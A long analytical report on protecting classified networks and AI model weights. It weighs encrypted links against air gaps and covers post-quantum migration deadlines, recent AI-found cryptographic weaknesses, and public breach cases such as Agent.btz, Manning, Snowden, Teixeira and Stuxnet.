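| --- | --- |
| Drop packets | They never arrive, and the sender's software may send them again |
| Delay packets | Calls break up and file transfers slow down |
| Reroute packets | The ciphertext takes a longer path, perhaps through another country |
| Record packets | The carrier keeps the ciphertext and the visible traffic pattern |
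| Alter, forge or repeat packets | The receiving encryptor detects and discards them |
| Read the contents | Impossible without the key or a flaw in the encryption |

Small interference can do a lot of damage and still look like a poor line. Most internet software slows down when packets go missing, because it assumes the network is congested. A standard approximation for the speed of one ordinary connection is

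rate ≈ (packet size ÷ round-trip time) × 1.22 ÷ √p

where p is the share of packets lost. Shannon gives figures for SIPRNet in January 2008: a delay of 139 milliseconds between the continental United States and Europe, with 0.06 percent of packets lost. If that delay is for the round trip, a connection using 1,400-byte packets could reach about 4 megabits per second. A carrier that secretly dropped one more packet in every hundred would cut this to about 1 megabit. Users can open several connections at once, and some newer software copes better with loss, but many would simply conclude that the secure network was slow.

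Uneven delay can make the encryptor drop packets. To detect repeated packets, an ordinary IPsec device keeps a window of the most recent counter values, 64 by default, and rejects anything older. At 10 gigabits per second with full-size packets, 64 packets pass in about 77 microseconds. If the carrier delays some packets by a millisecond and lets the rest through, the device rejects the delayed ones. Fast links should therefore have a larger window, which administrators can set.

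People may also stop using a secure link that keeps failing. A frustrated officer may pick up an ordinary phone instead.

### Spare routes and rationing

The best remedy is a second route that does not share the first one's weak points. Suppose each line is down 1 percent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If the two lines fail independently, both will be down at once for about 53 minutes a year. If a tenth of each line's downtime comes from a shared cause, such as damage to a trench that carries both cables, that rises to about nine and a half hours. Shared weaknesses limit the value of a second layer of encryption in the same way.

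Two carriers may rent fibre in the same cable, so buying from both does not guarantee separate paths. The customer needs to know the physical routes, which DISA has struggled to find out overseas. Shannon listed separate physical paths for the SIPRNet hub serving US Southern Command in Miami among the network's accomplishments in 2008, which suggests that even a major headquarters had lacked them until then.

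A government that owns its fibre has an accurate map of it and controls the routing, but anchors and excavators cut it as easily as leased fibre, and it still needs repair crews. Owned lines are therefore most useful alongside leased lines on other routes.

When many lines fail at once, the US Telecommunications Service Priority programme requires carriers to restore registered circuits before others, in order of their assigned priority level. But the programme can't add repair ships or compel foreign ones to sail. Nikolich and Gallo say the United States has no strategy for repairing cables cut in several theatres at once, and they want a federal authority with emergency powers to rank the repairs.

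Until the repairs are done, the military can ration the remaining capacity with a long-standing order called MINIMIZE, which tells users to hold back messages and calls unrelated to the emergency. If the base of 2,000 people that normally uses 2 gigabits per second fell back to a satellite link of 200 megabits per second, everyone could still be on the phone at once. A compressed call needs about 46 kilobits per second in each direction after encryption, so the calls would use less than half the link. The base would have to stop video and could no longer pad its traffic to the old constant rate, so an observer would see the change.

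### The isolated site and the training cluster

An air-gapped site avoids all these failures. Nobody outside can flood it with traffic or disconnect it by cutting a cable, and like the German wind turbines, it can keep running without a remote connection as long as it has power and cooling. But distant users can never connect to it. For SIPRNet, that would be worse than the outages, since a network that is down for 88 hours a year still works 99 percent of the time.

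A training cluster's main work is computing, so a run can continue while the outside link is down if all the chips and data are on one site. Remote staff can't watch the run during that time, so the company needs people on site who can deal with faults. Link failures disrupt a run more when it is spread across several sites, because the sites must keep exchanging updates. When the link between them fails, the company can pause the run, continue at one site with less hardware, or let the sites train separately for a while if the training method allows it. A saved copy of the model limits how much work the company loses.

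The cost of an outage is mostly idle hardware. If a run uses 100,000 chips that cost $2 an hour each and has to stop completely whenever the link is down, each hour of outage wastes $200,000.

| Links | Hours down per year | Cost of idle chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One line | 88 | $17.5 million |
| Two lines with a tenth of their downtime in common | 9.5 | $1.9 million |
| Two independent lines | 0.9 | $0.2 million |

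On these invented figures, a second line would be worth up to about $16 million a year, even if it shared some weaknesses with the first. A good land line should fail less often than in this example, so the benefit would be smaller. An outage would matter more to data centres that serve the finished model, because customers would notice at once and some may depend on the model for urgent work.

A training company can tolerate some downtime, so it can disconnect when it suspects an intruder. T-Mobile's security chief and three colleagues did this in 2024. After months of searching, they went to a data centre in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system, SC Media reported. For the cluster above, a day offline would cost at most $4.8 million in idle chips, which is little compared with losing the weights. A commander in the middle of an operation, however, may have to keep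 using a network despite a suspected breach.

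## How long the secrets must last

Intercepted traffic can do damage decades after it is recorded, whereas a cut cable does its damage at once. Someone who taps the fibre between Virginia and Germany can store the ciphertext until there is a way to decrypt it, which is known as "harvest now, decrypt later". In a release of 2 December, NSA (2026) warned that adversaries were already doing this.

A state can afford to record traffic on the links it cares about. A full 10-gigabit link carries about 39 petabytes a year. At an assumed price of $10 a terabyte, storing a year of that traffic costs about $400,000. Constant-rate padding makes the recording bigger, because the eavesdropper can't tell padding from data and has to keep both.

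### What a quantum computer would break

A large quantum computer would threaten some parts of an encrypted tunnel and leave others almost untouched.

| Part of the tunnel | Usual method | What the attacker could do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Encryption of packets | AES-256 | Nothing practical |
| Key exchange | Diffie-Hellman, with ordinary numbers or elliptic curves | Work out the session key from a recording |
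| Signatures | RSA or elliptic curves | Forge new signatures, but not read old traffic |
| Pre-placed keys | Random symmetric keys | Nothing practical |

The danger to key exchange and signatures comes from an algorithm that the mathematician Peter Shor published in 1994. It finds hidden repetition in a calculation. In the earlier example with small numbers, Alice kept 7 secret and sent Bob 17, the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23. An eavesdropper can define

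f(a, b) = the remainder when 5ᵃ × 17ᵇ is divided by 23

Because 17 stands for 5⁷, the result depends only on a + 7b. Adding 7 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves it unchanged, and anyone who finds that pattern has found Alice's secret. With realistic numbers, an ordinary computer has no fast way to find it. A quantum computer can process a combination of all values of a and b together, so that the wrong answers mostly cancel out and the pattern remains. Much the same method breaks RSA by factoring large numbers, and it also works on elliptic curves.

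AES has no such pattern for Shor's algorithm to exploit. The best known quantum attack on it, Grover's algorithm, reduces a search of 2²⁵⁶ keys to about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would still take about 10²² years at a billion steps a second. A tunnel that relies on AES-256 and a pre-placed key therefore avoids the quantum weakness of a public-key exchange, though someone may still steal the key.

With forward secrecy, an attacker using Shor's algorithm can still read the traffic but has to break each session separately. In the network of 50 sites that agree on new keys every day, the 1,225 pairs create about 447,000 sessions a year. At ten minutes each, one quantum computer would need eight and a half years to open a year's traffic. An attacker would use traffic analysis to help pick the sessions that looked most interesting, perhaps those from the night before an operation.

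### How big a machine it would take

Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed to break RSA-2048 encryption, which uses 2,048-bit numbers, have fallen quickly. In 2019 Craig Gidney and Martin Ekerå calculated that it would take 20 million physical qubits, the basic components of a quantum computer, most of them to correct errors in the others. Gidney lowered the figure to under a million in 2025. In February 2026 the Sydney start-up Iceberg Quantum introduced a design called Pinnacle, which it estimated would need fewer than 100,000. R Street, a think tank, links the growing sense of urgency to designs such as Pinnacle.

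In March 2026 a Google team published an estimate that a quantum computer could break the 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption protecting much internet traffic with about a twentieth as many qubits as earlier work had suggested. Researchers at Caltech and the start-up Oratomic published an estimate for machines built from individually trapped atoms, which are slower but may need far fewer qubits.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Run time |
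| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gidney and Ekerå, 2019 | RSA-2048 | 20 million | 8 hours |
| Gidney, 2025 | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
| Iceberg Quantum, 2026 | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | About a month |
| Google, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Caltech and Oratomic, 2026 | 256-bit elliptic curve | 26,000 | A few days |

Much of the 200-fold reduction in qubits needed to break RSA comes from accepting a longer run. The 2019 design uses 160 million qubit-hours, and Iceberg's uses roughly 70 million. The smaller design is still bad news for defenders, because an intelligence service that has recorded encrypted traffic can wait a month, and a small machine is easier to build than a big one.

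All five exist only on paper, and they assume error rates that engineers would have to maintain across the whole machine for the whole run. Forecasts of when someone will build one differ widely, and the computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes that experts disagree even on whether anyone will (*The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms*, SMBlog, 2026). Speakers at a national security conference in August thought such a machine was closer than people had believed (*The Real Threat of Quantum to Cryptography*, AFCEA, 2026). Google aims to replace its own vulnerable encryption by 2029 (Otto, *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, 2026).

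Longer keys of the same kind would protect the secrets for only a little longer. Breaking RSA-3072 takes a somewhat larger quantum computer or a longer run than breaking RSA-2048, but Shor's algorithm remains efficient on larger numbers.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, proposed a simple test for whether an organisation has a problem. It does if

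X + Y > Z

where X is the number of years its secrets must stay secret, Y is the number of years it needs to replace its vulnerable encryption, and Z is the number of years until someone can break that encryption. The organisation goes on sending vulnerable messages for Y years, and the last of them must stay secret for another X.

An intelligence report may have to stay secret for 25 years, perhaps because it would identify a source. If the network finishes its migration at the end of 2031, five years from now, and a capable quantum computer appears in ten years, then X + Y is 30 and Z is 10. The last vulnerable report, sent at the end of 2031, should stay secret until 2056, but an enemy with a recording of it could read it from 2036, 20 years too early.

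Faster migration helps only with future reports. Even if the network finished migrating tonight, making Y zero, 25 would still be more than 10. By 2036, any such report sent since 2011 and recorded in transit would be readable before its 25 years of secrecy ended.

Model weights do much better on this test. Suppose they lose most of their value in three years because newer models overtake them.

| Secret | X | Y | X + Y | If the break comes in 10 years | If it comes in 4 years |
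| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence report | 25 | 5 | 30 | Exposed for 20 years | Exposed for 26 years |
| Weights, slow migration | 3 | 5 | 8 | Safe | Exposed for 4 years |
| Weights, fast migration | 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | Safe | Safe, by six months |

Even with secrets that had to last only two years instead of three, the company with the slow migration would still have a problem if the encryption were broken in four years.

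The weakest assumption here is the three years, a guess about commercial value. A model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous after customers have moved on to a better model, unless similar models are freely available by then. The link may also carry research notes that apply to later models, and customers' conversations, some of which people would want kept private for life. A company should set a separate X for each of these.

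The test also requires a single value for Z, but nobody knows what it is. A state that built such a machine would probably keep it secret, so a careful planner would use the earliest date that seems credible.

### The American timetable

NSA has responded to the quantum threat with CNSA 2.0, its list of approved public algorithms for national security systems. That legal category covers classified networks, weapon systems and most other Pentagon and intelligence agency systems. Morgan Stern, who leads NSA's work on the transition, presented the list in March in *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026).

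| Purpose | Algorithm |
| --- | --- |
| Encrypting data | AES-256 |
| Agreeing on keys | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Signing | ML-DSA-87 |
| Signing software and firmware | LMS or XMSS |
| Hashing, which condenses data to a short fingerprint | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |

Unlike Diffie-Hellman, ML-KEM relies on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. In a toy version, Alice's secret is again 7. She multiplies it by a public number, 5, and adds a small random error of 1 to get 36. She then divides by 23 and publishes the remainder, 13. Anyone can find a single unknown by trying every possibility, but the real system has 1,024 unknowns and a small error in every equation. Nobody has published an efficient way to solve that on any kind of computer. ML-DSA uses closely related mathematics. Cryptographers call both lattice-based because the problem amounts to finding a nearby point in a grid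 with many dimensions.

The deadlines come from several documents, and news reports have sometimes mixed them up. The two most relevant to SIPRNet and JWICS are a policy of the Committee on National Security Systems and a strategy that the Pentagon, now called the Department of War, cleared for release on 1 April. According to an October announcement by NSA (2026), the committee's policy requires new commercial equipment for national security systems to be able to use quantum-resistant algorithms from 2027. By 2030, owners must phase out older systems that can't. Otto gives the start date for the 2027 requirement as 1 January.

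The Department of War's *Post Quantum Cryptography Strategy* (2026) covers all of the department's systems, classified or not. Each system must support post-quantum cryptography by 31 December 2030 or go out of service, and must use it by 31 December 2031, in both cases "unless otherwise noted". The work includes upgrading inline network encryptors, HAIPEs and the older link encryptors, as well as the NSA infrastructure that supplies their keys.

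The department also wants pre-placed keys gone by the end of 2030, except where NSA's key infrastructure supplies them to high-assurance devices. It accepts those keys as protection against quantum computers. CSfC guidance has offered pre-placed keys as a stopgap, so CSfC customers should check how long that option will last.

President Trump's executive order of 22 June, *Securing the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* (2026), attracted more attention but sets no migration deadline for classified networks. It tells the White House budget office to require agencies to move their most important systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and to post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order excludes national security systems in its clause on reviewing inventories, and the exclusion most naturally reads as covering the deadlines too. For the excluded systems,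 the order asks only for a yearly progress report from NSA's director, the first due on 19 December.

| Deadline | Requirement | Does it cover national security systems? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 January 2027 | New commercial equipment can use quantum-resistant algorithms | Yes |
| End of 2030 | Department of War retires systems that can't support them | Yes |
| End of 2031 | All Department of War systems use them | Yes |
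| End of 2030 | Other agencies' most important systems use them for key exchange | No |
| End of 2031 | Other agencies' most important systems use them for signatures | No |

The budget office's memo to agencies, the White House's *Execution of the Migration to Post Quantum Cryptography* (2026), sets a softer general aim of removing as much quantum risk "as feasible" by the end of 2030. The White House's summary *President Donald J. Trump Secures the Nation Against Advanced Cryptographic Attacks* describes a separate presidential memorandum in June on the cybersecurity of national security systems, but mentions no quantum deadline in that memorandum.

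### Anthropic's lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, the family that includes ML-KEM and ML-DSA, presenting results found by one of its unreleased models. Three of the papers support the security of some lattice systems. The fourth describes a new quantum attack on certain structured lattices.

ML-KEM's designers used a structured lattice, building its equations in blocks. They generated each block by shifting a single list of 256 numbers one place at a time, rather than filling it with independent random numbers. This makes keys much smaller, but it also gives an attacker a pattern to look for. The new attack runs in quasi-polynomial time, which means that as keys get longer, the work grows faster than any fixed power of their length but much more slowly than with an exponential attack.

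The attack needs a quantum computer and is far from practical even with one. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of outside cryptographers who assessed the papers, found that the attack does not break the US standards but expected it to improve. Anthropic agreed that the results had no practical consequences for today's systems, but said they "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" (Matishak and Martin 2026, in *Feds*).

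NIST (2026), which publishes both standards, announced on 3 December that it had assessed Anthropic's results and remained confident in the standards. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also saw no threat to post-quantum cryptography and told organisations to keep to their existing timetables, according to Woollacott (2026).

### The weaknesses nobody has named

On 2 December, two days after the lattice papers came out, NSA revealed that AI companies had told the government about separate findings that affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It urged owners of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately. In a joint statement that day, NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office said the findings did not present an immediate and widespread threat.

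Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed on 5 December that they were among the companies. While testing unreleased models, each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithm and are withholding their methods, but they said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are unrelated to the lattice papers. Both companies have brought their own migration forward by several years, to the first half of 2027.

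| | Lattice papers | Undisclosed weaknesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found by | An Anthropic model | Anthropic and OpenAI models, separately |
| Affects | Structured lattices, the basis of the new standards | Some cryptography now in use, but not the new standards |
| Details | Published, with computer-checked proofs | Withheld |
| Needs a quantum computer | Yes | Not stated |

Outsiders base most of what they believe about the undisclosed weaknesses on the technical guidance NSA published with its warning. NSA told operators to look for algorithms it has not approved, including elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521, both of which have longer keys than the common 256-bit curves. It suggested P-384 or 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where post-quantum signatures are not yet available.

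In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* (2026), cryptography engineer Valsorda concluded from this that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Valsorda also noticed that NSA had dropped its usual objection to combining an older curve with ML-KEM, apparently because that combination is the quickest to deploy. Since NSA reported no advance in quantum hardware, Valsorda thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers. Bellovin reads the guidance similarly. The Financial Times reported that the findings do not break RSA-2048, which is consistent with this reading.

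NSA's list could have a more innocent explanation. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that NSA usually approves only one algorithm in each family, so leaving one out does not mean it is insecure. Matishak and Martin add that NSA has not called any of the listed algorithms broken, and that none of them had approval for national security systems anyway. Valsorda's inference from the list is plausible but not established.

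The NCSC had more information than the public did. After a briefing from the Americans, it confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and concerned algorithms in use, The Record reported. It also called on 2 December for urgent action in line with its existing timetable, whose most important steps should be complete by 1 January 2031, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC Post-Quantum Cryptography Advice* (2026).

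The affected algorithms are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell whether classified encryptors are affected. If Valsorda is right, the immediate problem doesn't affect a CSfC gateway that uses P-384, which NSA's older list allows. A HAIPE may use algorithms that NSA has never published, and outsiders can't assess those. NSA addressed its warning to the owners of national security systems, but it addresses most of its guidance to them, so the choice of audience is little evidence either way.

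Because of the secrecy, administrators don't know which algorithm is weak, so they can't tell which recordings are at risk. But publishing the attack would give it to anyone with a stock of recordings. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complains that the experts who could explain the problem are staying quiet, and cites a Reuters report that NSA has since halted the labs' AI research on cryptography and proposed rules for future work.

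The discoveries matter for Mosca's inequality because they show that Z need not depend on quantum hardware. If an ordinary computer can break an algorithm, Z may already be close to zero. In that case, even weights that stay valuable for only two years fail the test until the company replaces the algorithm.

### Firmware and old hardware

An encryptor's protection against forged updates may be impossible to upgrade. When the device starts, it checks the signature on its firmware, the software built into it, using a public key that the manufacturer stored on a chip called the root of trust. If that key is in memory that can't be rewritten, or the circuit can check only RSA signatures, the owner has to replace the hardware.

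Once someone can forge the old signatures, they can make a malicious update that the device accepts as genuine. A later patch does not reliably fix this, because the device checks the patch with the same broken method and would also accept an attacker's version. The owner therefore has to switch the device to a new signature method before the old one is broken. In October NSA called this kind of threat "trust now, exploit later." The Department of War fears forged updates to weapons, and technicians cannot reach some of its equipment, such as satellites.

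NSA wants LMS or XMSS for signing firmware partly because their security depends only on a hash function, which is older and simpler mathematics than lattices. Their drawback is that each signature uses up a one-time key. If a manufacturer used the same key twice, perhaps after restoring a server from a backup, an attacker could forge signatures.

Key and signature sizes are another obstacle. An ML-KEM-1024 public key is 1,568 bytes, compared with about 97 for P-384, so it does not fit in one 1,500-byte packet. An ML-DSA-87 signature is 4,627 bytes, compared with 96 for P-384. A modern server can easily handle these sizes, but a radio designed twenty years ago may lack the memory or bandwidth. NSA tells buyers to insist on spare memory and processing power so that they can change algorithms again later. The NCSC makes a similar case in *Cryptographic agility* (NCSC, 2026), because cryptography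 is changing faster than people are used to.

Old equipment also does more harm to signatures than to secrecy. Stern explains that when 99 percent of devices have migrated, about 98 percent of conversations are safe, because both ends must have the new method and 0.99 × 0.99 is about 0.98. But if the network still accepts old credentials from the last 1 percent, an attacker can forge one and pose as any of those devices. Signatures are protected only once the owner revokes the old credentials. Stern's suggested schedule reaches that step in the fourth year or later, so five years for Y is a reasonable guess for a large network but may be too short for one with many old radios.

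### Whether only a gap removes the risk

Supporters of a physical gap argue that some secrets must last longer than any encryption algorithm can be trusted. Bellovin mentions secrets that NSA wants to keep for 75 years or more, but NSA's advice on encryption has changed much faster. By his account, NSA urged people to move from RSA to elliptic curves in 2005, then in 2015 told those who had not yet moved to hold off, and NIST finished post-quantum standards only in 2024. A 25-year secret sent in 2005 under the best advice of the day must stay safe until 2030, and anyone who recorded the encrypted message may be able to read it before then. A physical gap avoids this risk because there is no link whose traffic could be recorded and later decrypted.

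The reply is that post-quantum or pre-placed keys remove most of this risk at far less cost. AES-256 has no known practical weakness, so the problem is mainly how to agree on its key, and an owner can do that in two unrelated ways at once. The encryptors run ML-KEM to get one secret, k₁, take a second, k₂, from a key that a courier delivered, and derive the session key as

k = H(k₁ ‖ k₂)

where H is a hash function. An attacker then needs both. IPsec has had a standard way to mix in a pre-placed key since 2020, and the Department of War objects to such keys in commercial equipment mainly when people use them in place of post-quantum key exchange. Using ML-KEM in both layers of a CSfC tunnel would help much less, since one advance against structured lattices could open both.

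Supporters of air gaps are right that some risk remains, and Anthropic's lattice paper is a fair reason to rate that risk a little higher than before. But they overstate what a gap does, because cutting a link can't protect traffic that has already crossed it. A gap also doesn't stop forged signatures, since an isolated site still gets its firmware and software from outside. A courier could carry in a malicious update with a perfectly forged signature, and the site would install it. So an isolated site needs post-quantum signatures as urgently as a connected one.

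An air gap still has an advantage for secrets that must last 50 or 75 years, and an agency with only a few such secrets can keep them off the network without air-gapping everything else. For model weights that matter for three years, the advantage is small once the company has replaced its old key exchange. Until then, the company should avoid sending the weights over a shared link under the old methods, because replacing the key exchange later would not protect traffic that had already been recorded.

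## Whether breaches come through the link at all

Nobody has publicly documented an outsider breaking the encryption on SIPRNet or JWICS. The known breaches of these networks involved a USB drive, a CD and sheets of paper. Some specialists conclude that the choice between encryption and a physical gap matters less than who can use the computers and what they can carry in and out.

Two software vendors made versions of this argument in 2026. Anand Kashyap, chief executive of the security company Fortanix, wrote in a Federal News Network commentary that an air gap stops attacks over a network but not an administrator, or someone with a stolen password, who logs in at the console. Sonatype's *An Air Gap Doesn’t Remove the Supply Chain* argues that isolation controls the path into a network but not what people bring in, such as updates, software packages and AI models. Both companies sell products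 for the problem they describe, so the public cases are better evidence than their opinions.

### Agent.btz

In October 2008, NSA analysts found a program on SIPRNet that was trying to send signals to its creator. The program had also infected JWICS. Lynn (2010), then deputy defense secretary, gave the official account in *Defending a New Domain*. A foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive that someone inserted into a US military laptop at a base in the Middle East. The code then spread through a Central Command network to classified and unclassified systems. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Foreign Affairs LIVE*, Lynn said the Pentagon had not previously thought anyone could penetrate its classified networks.

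Investigators were less certain how it began. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011), based on interviews with two dozen officials and others, reported that they collected thousands of drives but never identified the first one. They thought someone in Afghanistan had probably used a drive at an internet café and then plugged it into a classified machine. F-Secure, the Finnish company that named the program Agent.btz, had seen it on a NATO government's military computers four months earlier. Many officials suspected Russian intelligence, but some thought criminals could have written it. Brookings' *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* also reported doubts about Lynn's version.

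The program may not have stolen anything. Officials told Nakashima they had no evidence that it ever reached its controller or delivered a secret document. It needed instructions from a computer outside, and the lack of an open route to the internet probably stopped it from getting them. (Nakashima calls the networks "air-gapped", but means only that they were separate from the internet.)

The encryptors were irrelevant because the drive was already on the red side of them. A strict physical gap would not have kept the drive out either. It would have stopped the program from spreading between sites over the network, though people could still have carried it on other drives. It might also have delayed the discovery, because an analyst on an NSA team that monitored the government's secure networks noticed the signals, and at a sealed site someone there would have had to notice them.

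In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide. Many officers in Iraq and Afghanistan carried them on lanyards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon computer networks attacked*, and the ban made it harder for them to share information. The Pentagon later lifted part of the ban.

### Manning, Snowden and Teixeira

Chelsea Manning was an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq with a SIPRNet computer. In *Pfc. Manning's Statement for the Providence Inquiry* (2013), she told a military court that she had downloaded the military's incident reports from the Iraq and Afghanistan wars around New Year 2010 as a backup, because the SIPRNet connection was slow and unreliable. The reports fitted on one rewritable CD, which she labelled and kept in the open. On 8 January she carried the CD out in her pocket, copied the files to her own laptop and returned the disc at the start of a later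 shift. She sent the files to WikiLeaks while on leave in the United States.

Manning later leaked diplomatic cables too. A captain had emailed her section a link to the State Department's collection on SIPRNet and told the analysts to use it in their work, so Manning, in Iraq, could read a cable about Iceland's bank debts. WikiLeaks published about 400,000 reports from Iraq alone.

The disc would not have looked out of place, since a witness at the trial said that the unit routinely put classified files on CDs because they were too big to email, and did not always mark the discs (Freedom of the Press Foundation, 2013). In their *Joint Statement for the Record*, Takai and Ferguson (2011) told the Senate that units in the field relied too heavily on removable media and that SIPRNet held a great deal of data with little or no access control. By then the Pentagon had disabled writing to removable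 media on all but about 12 percent of SIPRNet computers and kept the exceptions under strict controls, such as special terminals that need two people.

Edward Snowden administered NSA computers in Hawaii as a contractor. The House Intelligence Committee's *Executive Summary of Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016) says he removed more than 1.5 million documents. It says he used his administrator's access to search colleagues' drives and obtained some of their credentials by misleading them. He began his mass downloads about ten months before he flew to Hong Kong in May 2013.

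The committee's summary does not explain how the files left the building. They most likely left on removable media, because the NSA let staff use it without a work reason, according to Internet Law Commentary's *Edward Snowden*, a blog post on the full review. The committee did not interview Snowden or his co-workers, and he and his supporters dispute its conclusions, as The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods* (2016) reported. He says he never shared the full set, so the number of documents he took is a poor measure of how many reached anyone else.

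Jack Teixeira maintained computers for an Air National Guard intelligence unit in Massachusetts and had JWICS access for that work. He began posting secrets on Discord, a chat service, around February 2022, according to the Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023). At first he typed out passages. Later, worried that someone would catch him copying text at work, he took documents home and photographed them. The Washington Times (2023) reported more than 40 images. Task & Purpose reported that they included Top Secret material on the war in Ukraine and that the leak strained relations with South Korea and Israel. He later pleaded guilty and received a 15-year sentence.

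Nobody monitored the unit's printers, and members of the three-person night crew could be alone for hours. A ban on removable media would not have stopped Teixeira, because he used paper. Colleagues caught him looking at intelligence or asking suspiciously detailed questions four times between the summer of 2022 and January 2023. They twice ordered him to stop, but three people deliberately withheld the details from security officials, though they knew they had to report them. Many in the unit believed anyone with a clearance and a JWICS login could read whatever they found there.

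None of the three needed to defeat an encryptor, since they all worked where the secrets were readable.

### Attacks on isolated systems

Stuxnet, a program discovered in 2010, was built to sabotage centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, and the program reached them on removable media. Accounts differ on whether the person who carried it in did so knowingly. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while showing operators normal readings, and may have destroyed about a thousand of them. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have not acknowledged it. Stuxnet could do its damage without sending anything back, so it had to cross the air gap only once.

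A spy also has to get data out. *Mind air gap GoldenJackal gooses government guardrails* (2024), by the Slovak security company ESET, describes how the hacking group GoldenJackal targeted isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from 2019, and at a government organisation in an EU country from 2022 to 2024. The group first infected an internet-connected computer. When staff moved USB drives between that computer and an isolated one, the drives carried hidden programs in and stolen files out. ESET did not find out how the group got into the first computer, and it inferred the existence of some of the programs from their effects.

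ESET (2021) reviewed all 17 publicly known toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks and found that every one used USB drives. None depended on the radio or sound signals that TEMPEST measures guard against. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes a North Korean campaign from December 2025 that also relied on removable media.

ESET most strongly recommends removing or disabling USB ports. An encrypted site can do that on almost every computer, because most of its data arrives over the network. An isolated site has to bring some data in by hand, so an air gap increases use of the route these attackers prefer. It can limit the danger by sending every drive through one checking station. Sonatype counts this as an advantage of isolation, since each transfer is deliberate and staff can inspect and record it. The embassy's staff apparently moved drives back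 and forth without such a check.

| Case | Separation | Route | Would a physical gap have stopped it? | What probably would have |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent.btz | Encrypted networks | In on a USB drive | No, though it could have limited the spread | Blocking or scanning drives |
| Manning | Encrypted network (SIPRNet) | Out on a CD | Not the copying, but far less would have been within reach | Disabling disc writing, limits on bulk downloads |
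| Snowden | NSA's internal networks | Out, probably on removable media | Not the copying, but less might have been within reach | Blocking drives, limits on administrators |
| Teixeira | Encrypted network (JWICS) | Out on paper | Yes, if the base had then had no access to the documents | Need-to-know checks, print monitoring, prompt reporting |
| Stuxnet | No internet connection, reportedly isolated | In on removable media | No | Checking everything carried in |
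| GoldenJackal | Isolated computers | In and out on USB drives | No, the gap was already there | One checking station, no programs run from drives |

### The breaches nobody hears about

These six cases are not a fair sample, because some breaches are easier to discover than others. WikiLeaks, newspapers and Discord users published what the three insiders took, which exposed the leaks. Malicious software leaves files that someone may eventually find. But a spy who records ciphertext from a cable and decrypts it elsewhere leaves nothing on the victim's network, and has good reason to keep the breach secret.

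Suppose, for illustration, that a country suffers ten serious breaches through people and drives and ten through its encrypted links, and that 60 percent of the first kind become public but only 2 percent of the second. On average, the public will hear of six breaches through people and drives and 0.2 through links. The chance that it hears of no link breaches is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 percent. Not hearing of any link breaches is therefore only weak evidence that none happened.

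The Crypto AG, Juniper and Walker cases show that interception can go on for years before the victims learn of it. Walker's case required both an insider to supply the keys and a link to intercept, so neither people nor links alone explain it.

Attacks on isolated systems are also hard to count. ESET did not publicly describe GoldenJackal's 2019 tools until 2024. A security company mostly sees attacks on computers that run its products, and the most secret sites are unlikely to send it reports.

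Attackers may go around encryption because it works. If the Pentagon removed the encryptors from SIPRNet, the link would quickly become the easiest way in, so the lack of known link breaches is no reason to spend less on encryption. That lack does suggest that a third or fourth encryptor in series would help less than better control of drives and logins.

### Zero trust

People who hold this view usually recommend zero trust, a policy of granting nobody access merely because they are inside the network. On an older network, staff log in once and can then open most of what they find. Under zero trust, each time someone requests a file, a server verifies their identity and the condition of their computer, decides whether their job requires the file, and logs the decision. In 2021, President Biden told federal agencies to plan for zero trust. In its 2022 strategy, the Pentagon aimed to reach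 a basic level of zero trust across the department by the end of fiscal 2027.

The Pentagon had been moving this way since WikiLeaks. Takai and Ferguson described a plan to give 500,000 SIPRNet users smart cards by the end of 2012, and then link each card to the holder's role so that servers could control what each holder saw. They explained that this would be hard because someone has to define many different roles and decide what each needs, and an intelligence analyst "will still need to have access to enormous amounts of data".

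Zero trust would probably have worked best against Teixeira. He needed access to the machines to maintain them but did not need to read the intelligence on them, and a server can enforce that distinction. It would have been less reliable against Manning, because her job was to search widely and an officer had pointed her section to the cables. A bulk-download alarm might have gone off as she exported the incident reports month by month, but her supervisors might well have accepted that she was making a backup.

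Administrators like Snowden are the hardest case, because they often control the systems that do the checking. Kashyap suggests using processors that keep data encrypted in memory even while a program uses it, so that an administrator can run the machine without seeing the data. His company sells security based on such hardware. These processors would not stop an authorised user from copying what appears on the screen.

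Both an encrypted network and an air-gapped site can check every request, as zero trust requires, so zero trust also does not settle the choice between them. An encrypted network that adopts it still needs its link encryptors.

### How far one person can reach

Supporters of a physical gap can reasonably reply that even if most breaches start with a person or a drive, the network determines how much that person or drive can reach. SIPRNet connected about 2,000 locations in 2011. Manning could take files from two wars and many embassies because they were all on one network. At a sealed site, she could have taken only what the site held.

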